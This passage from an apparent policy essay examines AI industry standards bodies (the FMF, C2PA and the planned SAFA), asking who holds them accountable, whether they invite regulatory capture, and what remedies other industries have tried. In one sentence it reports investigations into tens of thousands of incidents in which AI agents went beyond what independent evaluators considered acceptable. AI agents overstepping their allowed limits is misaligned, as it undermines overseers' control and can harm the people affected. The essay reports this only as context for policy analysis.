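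Suppose a member company follows the FMF's cyber report and decides that its model's help to attackers is not "significant", and criminals then use the model to attack a hospital. The hospital could sue the company, and California's attorney general could ask whether it had followed its own published framework. Neither could easily make the FMF explain why it left "significant" undefined. A congressional committee can question the FMF's director, who has already testified, and Congress can respond with a law. But member companies have the most immediate power over the FMF because it depends on their fees, so it is accountable mainly to the companies it advises.

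C2PA does better on openness and has been candid about some dangers. Kaye and Dixon point out that, in its own analysis of harms, C2PA says its system could lead to people losing control of personal information and to the enforced suppression of speech.

C2PA has a mixed record on protecting the public. It has adopted some suggestions from outside researchers, but an approved tool accepted a forged Nikon picture months after Nikon had revoked the camera's certificate. A company that fails certification can use the dispute process in its agreement. A photographer whose phone exposes her location has no such agreement, and C2PA does not have to answer her, so she has to complain to the phone maker or, in Europe, to a data protection authority.

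Almost none of these questions can be answered yet for SAFA. All three companies already belong to the FMF, so given the WTO's coherence principle, SAFA's charter should explain why the FMF couldn't take on the work. Austin (2026) argues in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that AI governance must at least be representative, transparent and accountable. SAFA would not meet that standard under the plans reported so far.

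### Who has the knowledge?

Regulatory capture happens when rules meant to protect the public come to serve the industry they govern. Usually an industry has to win over a regulator, but in a consortium it writes the standards itself. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, a critic of the planners, agreed that AI needs guardrails but said that "the dispute is over who writes them", according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. His company competes with the planners, so he has an interest in the answer. Common Dreams' *Advocates Say Last Thing That Should Be Allowed Is Letting Billionaire Tech* (2026) reports a similar objection from campaigners with no product to sell, who urged lawmakers to listen to independent experts.

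Defenders of industry-set standards usually argue that only the developers know enough to write them. *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members* (Confino, 2023) quotes Mark Fagan, who teaches public policy at Harvard, as saying that regulators "will always be behind" people who know how a system was built and what data went into it. The companies do hold much of the evidence, including some that outsiders couldn't have compiled. For example, Fladgate, citing Axios, says that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which AI agents went beyond what independent evaluators considered acceptable.

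This is a good reason to require evidence from developers and seek their advice, but a much weaker reason to let them decide how much risk is acceptable, because that isn't a technical question. Aviation offers a warning. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX because they knew the aircraft best. After two crashes killed 346 people, Congress tightened the agency's control over those employees in 2020. Fagan himself put the burden of preventing undue influence on policymakers, since companies will naturally argue for their shareholders' interests.

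Outsiders can also have the expertise to find and explain failures. A photographer found the flaw in Nikon's camera, and METR helped to explain the attack on Hugging Face. But few organisations can do METR's work. ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter, has described METR as having a "monopoly on trust" and raised the idea of jury duty for AI researchers. Drawing assessors from a large pool would make it harder for any one company to gain influence over them, though many people with the right skills work for its rivals.

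### Do private standards hold off legislation?

Critics also suspect that companies write standards to avoid legislation. Senator Bernie Sanders called in September 2026 for binding international rules instead of voluntary industry standards, CNA reported. Supporters answer that Congress is stalled, so the realistic alternative to an industry standard is no standard.

Both claims have some support. Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI, although polls suggest the public favours regulation. Austin cites one poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation, and another in which 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. The companies have also asked for rules. According to ETV Bharat, OpenAI's Chris Lehane called on the government to set formal safety standards and create a regulator.

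Evidence from other industries suggests that self-regulation works better when a law looks likely. In 2000, John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett found that American factories cut their toxic emissions faster in states where more people belonged to environmental groups. The researchers took higher membership as a sign of a greater threat of regulation.

Video games are an encouraging case. After senators threatened to legislate on violent games, the industry created a ratings board in 1994. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) then sent teenagers into shops to try to buy games rated for people aged 17 and over. The share who succeeded fell from 85% in 2000 to 13% in 2013. Congress never passed the law. But the FTC measured and published the results, and testing a frontier model is far harder than sending a teenager into a shop.

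A standard that delays a law can still help the public if someone independent measures what it achieves. Readers can also check how companies use the standard. The charge that SAFA's members use it to hold off legislation will be well founded if they cite its existence in letters opposing a bill, but will look much weaker if they support a bill that would put SAFA under a regulator.

Austin also sees a danger from the government. The White House Accord appears to approve regular meetings between companies to set safety standards, but the administration could threaten antitrust enforcement against coordination it dislikes, such as slowing development. Andrew Ferguson, whose FTC is investigating several signatories, was appointed to the administration's AI task force. A private body that depends on informal permission may write whatever standards the current administration prefers, without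 Congress or the public having chosen them.

### Who is missing from the room

SAFA's three planners are American companies, but the models will affect people in every country. In October 2026 a project run jointly by a centre at National Law University Delhi and the Global Network Initiative published an open letter calling for human rights to be central to AI governance. APC's *MAP-AI Open Letter* (2026) reports that a coalition of 80 civil society groups, academics and other experts endorsed it. The Global Network Initiative brings together technology companies, human rights groups, academics and investors. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier 2026), by the initiative's director, compares four recent open letters on AI governance and finds that they share concerns but propose different approaches. A consortium's organisers therefore can't assume that one invited group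 speaks for the rest.

Consortia have practical reasons for leaving such groups out. Working groups meet for years, usually in English and often at hours convenient for people in California. A charity in Nairobi or Delhi may have only one person who could follow the cryptography. Some of the work, such as the details of how a model can help with a pathogen, is also too dangerous to share widely.

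Less of the work needs to be secret than members may claim. A developer must protect its test questions, but it can discuss in public how much extra risk is tolerable and who should hear about an accident. C2PA has even less need for secrecy, because anyone can read its specification. The cost of taking part is a real obstacle, but funding can remove it. The EU pays organisations representing consumers, workers and environmental groups to take part in European standards work, although they lack the votes that national bodies have. C2PA's steering committee includes some of the richest companies in the world, so it could easily pay for a few participants from countries where taking a photograph can be dangerous.

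### What outsiders achieved from inside

Access Now, an international digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020. It had valued the discussions with other members, but it saw no sign that the Partnership had changed the companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. It also wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and similar technologies that enable mass surveillance, and the Partnership did not support one. Non-profits made up more than half the membership at the time, but this majority did not give them much influence over what companies did.

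The Partnership has had more success with narrower questions. In 2023 Adobe, OpenAI, TikTok and others endorsed its guidance on synthetic media, which the human rights group WITNESS had helped develop. Supporters agreed to publish case studies of how they applied it, which outsiders can check.

WITNESS was working on provenance before C2PA existed. Its 2019 report *Ticks or It Didn't Happen* warned that systems for proving a picture's origin could endanger the people who took it and cast suspicion on anyone who couldn't use such systems. WITNESS later joined C2PA and led its work on threats and harms, although it had no seat on the steering committee. WITNESS argued that credentials should record how a file was made without requiring its maker's identity.

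C2PA's redaction feature and its decision to leave personal identity to a separate group both fit what WITNESS wanted, though C2PA hasn't said how much WITNESS influenced either. WITNESS did not get binding rules for products, so manufacturers still decide how much control photographers have.

WITNESS joined early and worked on the text of a specification, where a persuasive expert can change a requirement. Access Now wanted companies to give up a technology that some of them sold, and no working group could make them do that. Two cases aren't conclusive, but a charity thinking of joining should probably ask whether it wants to change a specification or what companies sell. If it wants to change what they sell, it may achieve more by campaigning for a law.

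### Remedies tried elsewhere

From 1977, the American accounting profession funded a Public Oversight Board, whose members came from outside the profession and supervised the system in which audit firms reviewed one another. In 2000, when the board planned special reviews of whether firms were following the rules on independence from their clients, the professional body said it would not pay for them. Enron collapsed the next year, and the board voted to dissolve itself in early 2002. Congress replaced it with a new oversight board funded by compulsory fees. Public members of SAFA should therefore have a budget that the companies can't cut off.

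Supervision by a government regulator isn't enough to keep a private body accountable. FINRA's predecessor was under federal supervision, yet two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, were the first to show that Nasdaq dealers appeared to be keeping trading costs artificially high, using public data in 1994. In 1996 the Securities and Exchange Commission found that FINRA's predecessor had failed to police the dealers, and the organization had to accept a board on which outsiders held at least half the seats. Reform required both the public data and a regulator able to act on it.

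**Votes for civil society and the global South.** The Forest Stewardship Council, founded in 1993, certifies timber from well-managed forests. It divides its members' votes equally among economic, social and environmental groups, and each group's votes equally between richer and poorer countries. This is much fairer than anything in AI standards. But forest owners and timber companies supported rival schemes, which came to cover more forest. Most of the forest the Council certified was in richer countries. Strict voting rules cannot stop companies from joining a more lenient organisation, so buyers or governments have to care which one companies choose.

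**Government oversight.** In October 2008, during the financial crisis, European governments pressed the IASB to let banks reclassify some of their assets, which could reduce the losses they reported. The board changed its rules within days and skipped its normal public consultation. The next year the organisation created a monitoring board of public authorities, which approves the appointment of its trustees. This made the organisation more clearly accountable, but government pressure had also caused it to skip the consultation. If officials observe SAFA's meetings, the record should include any requests they make.

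**Sunset clauses.** In 2009 the main phone makers promised the European Commission that they would adopt a common charger. The agreement expired in 2012, and signatories extended it to 2014. By the Commission's count, the number of charger types fell from 30 to three, but Apple kept its own connector. Companies offered a new voluntary agreement in 2018, but the Commission considered it inadequate, and in 2022 the EU passed a law requiring USB-C on new phones from the end of 2024. The expiry date forced the parties to review their progress, and the Commission could credibly threaten a law. The Munich election accord also had an end date, but it required no joint report and no legislature was waiting to act, so it simply ended.

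The IASB prints the objections of members who vote against a standard. Two members dissented from the 2008 change for banks, so investors could read the case against it alongside the new rule. Their dissent did not stop the change, and its influence on the later replacement of the whole standard is hard to measure, but publishing it took almost no resources. The FMF could similarly let outside experts it consults add a signed paragraph to the brief if they disagree with a threshold. Officials who cite the brief would then know which parts the experts disputed.
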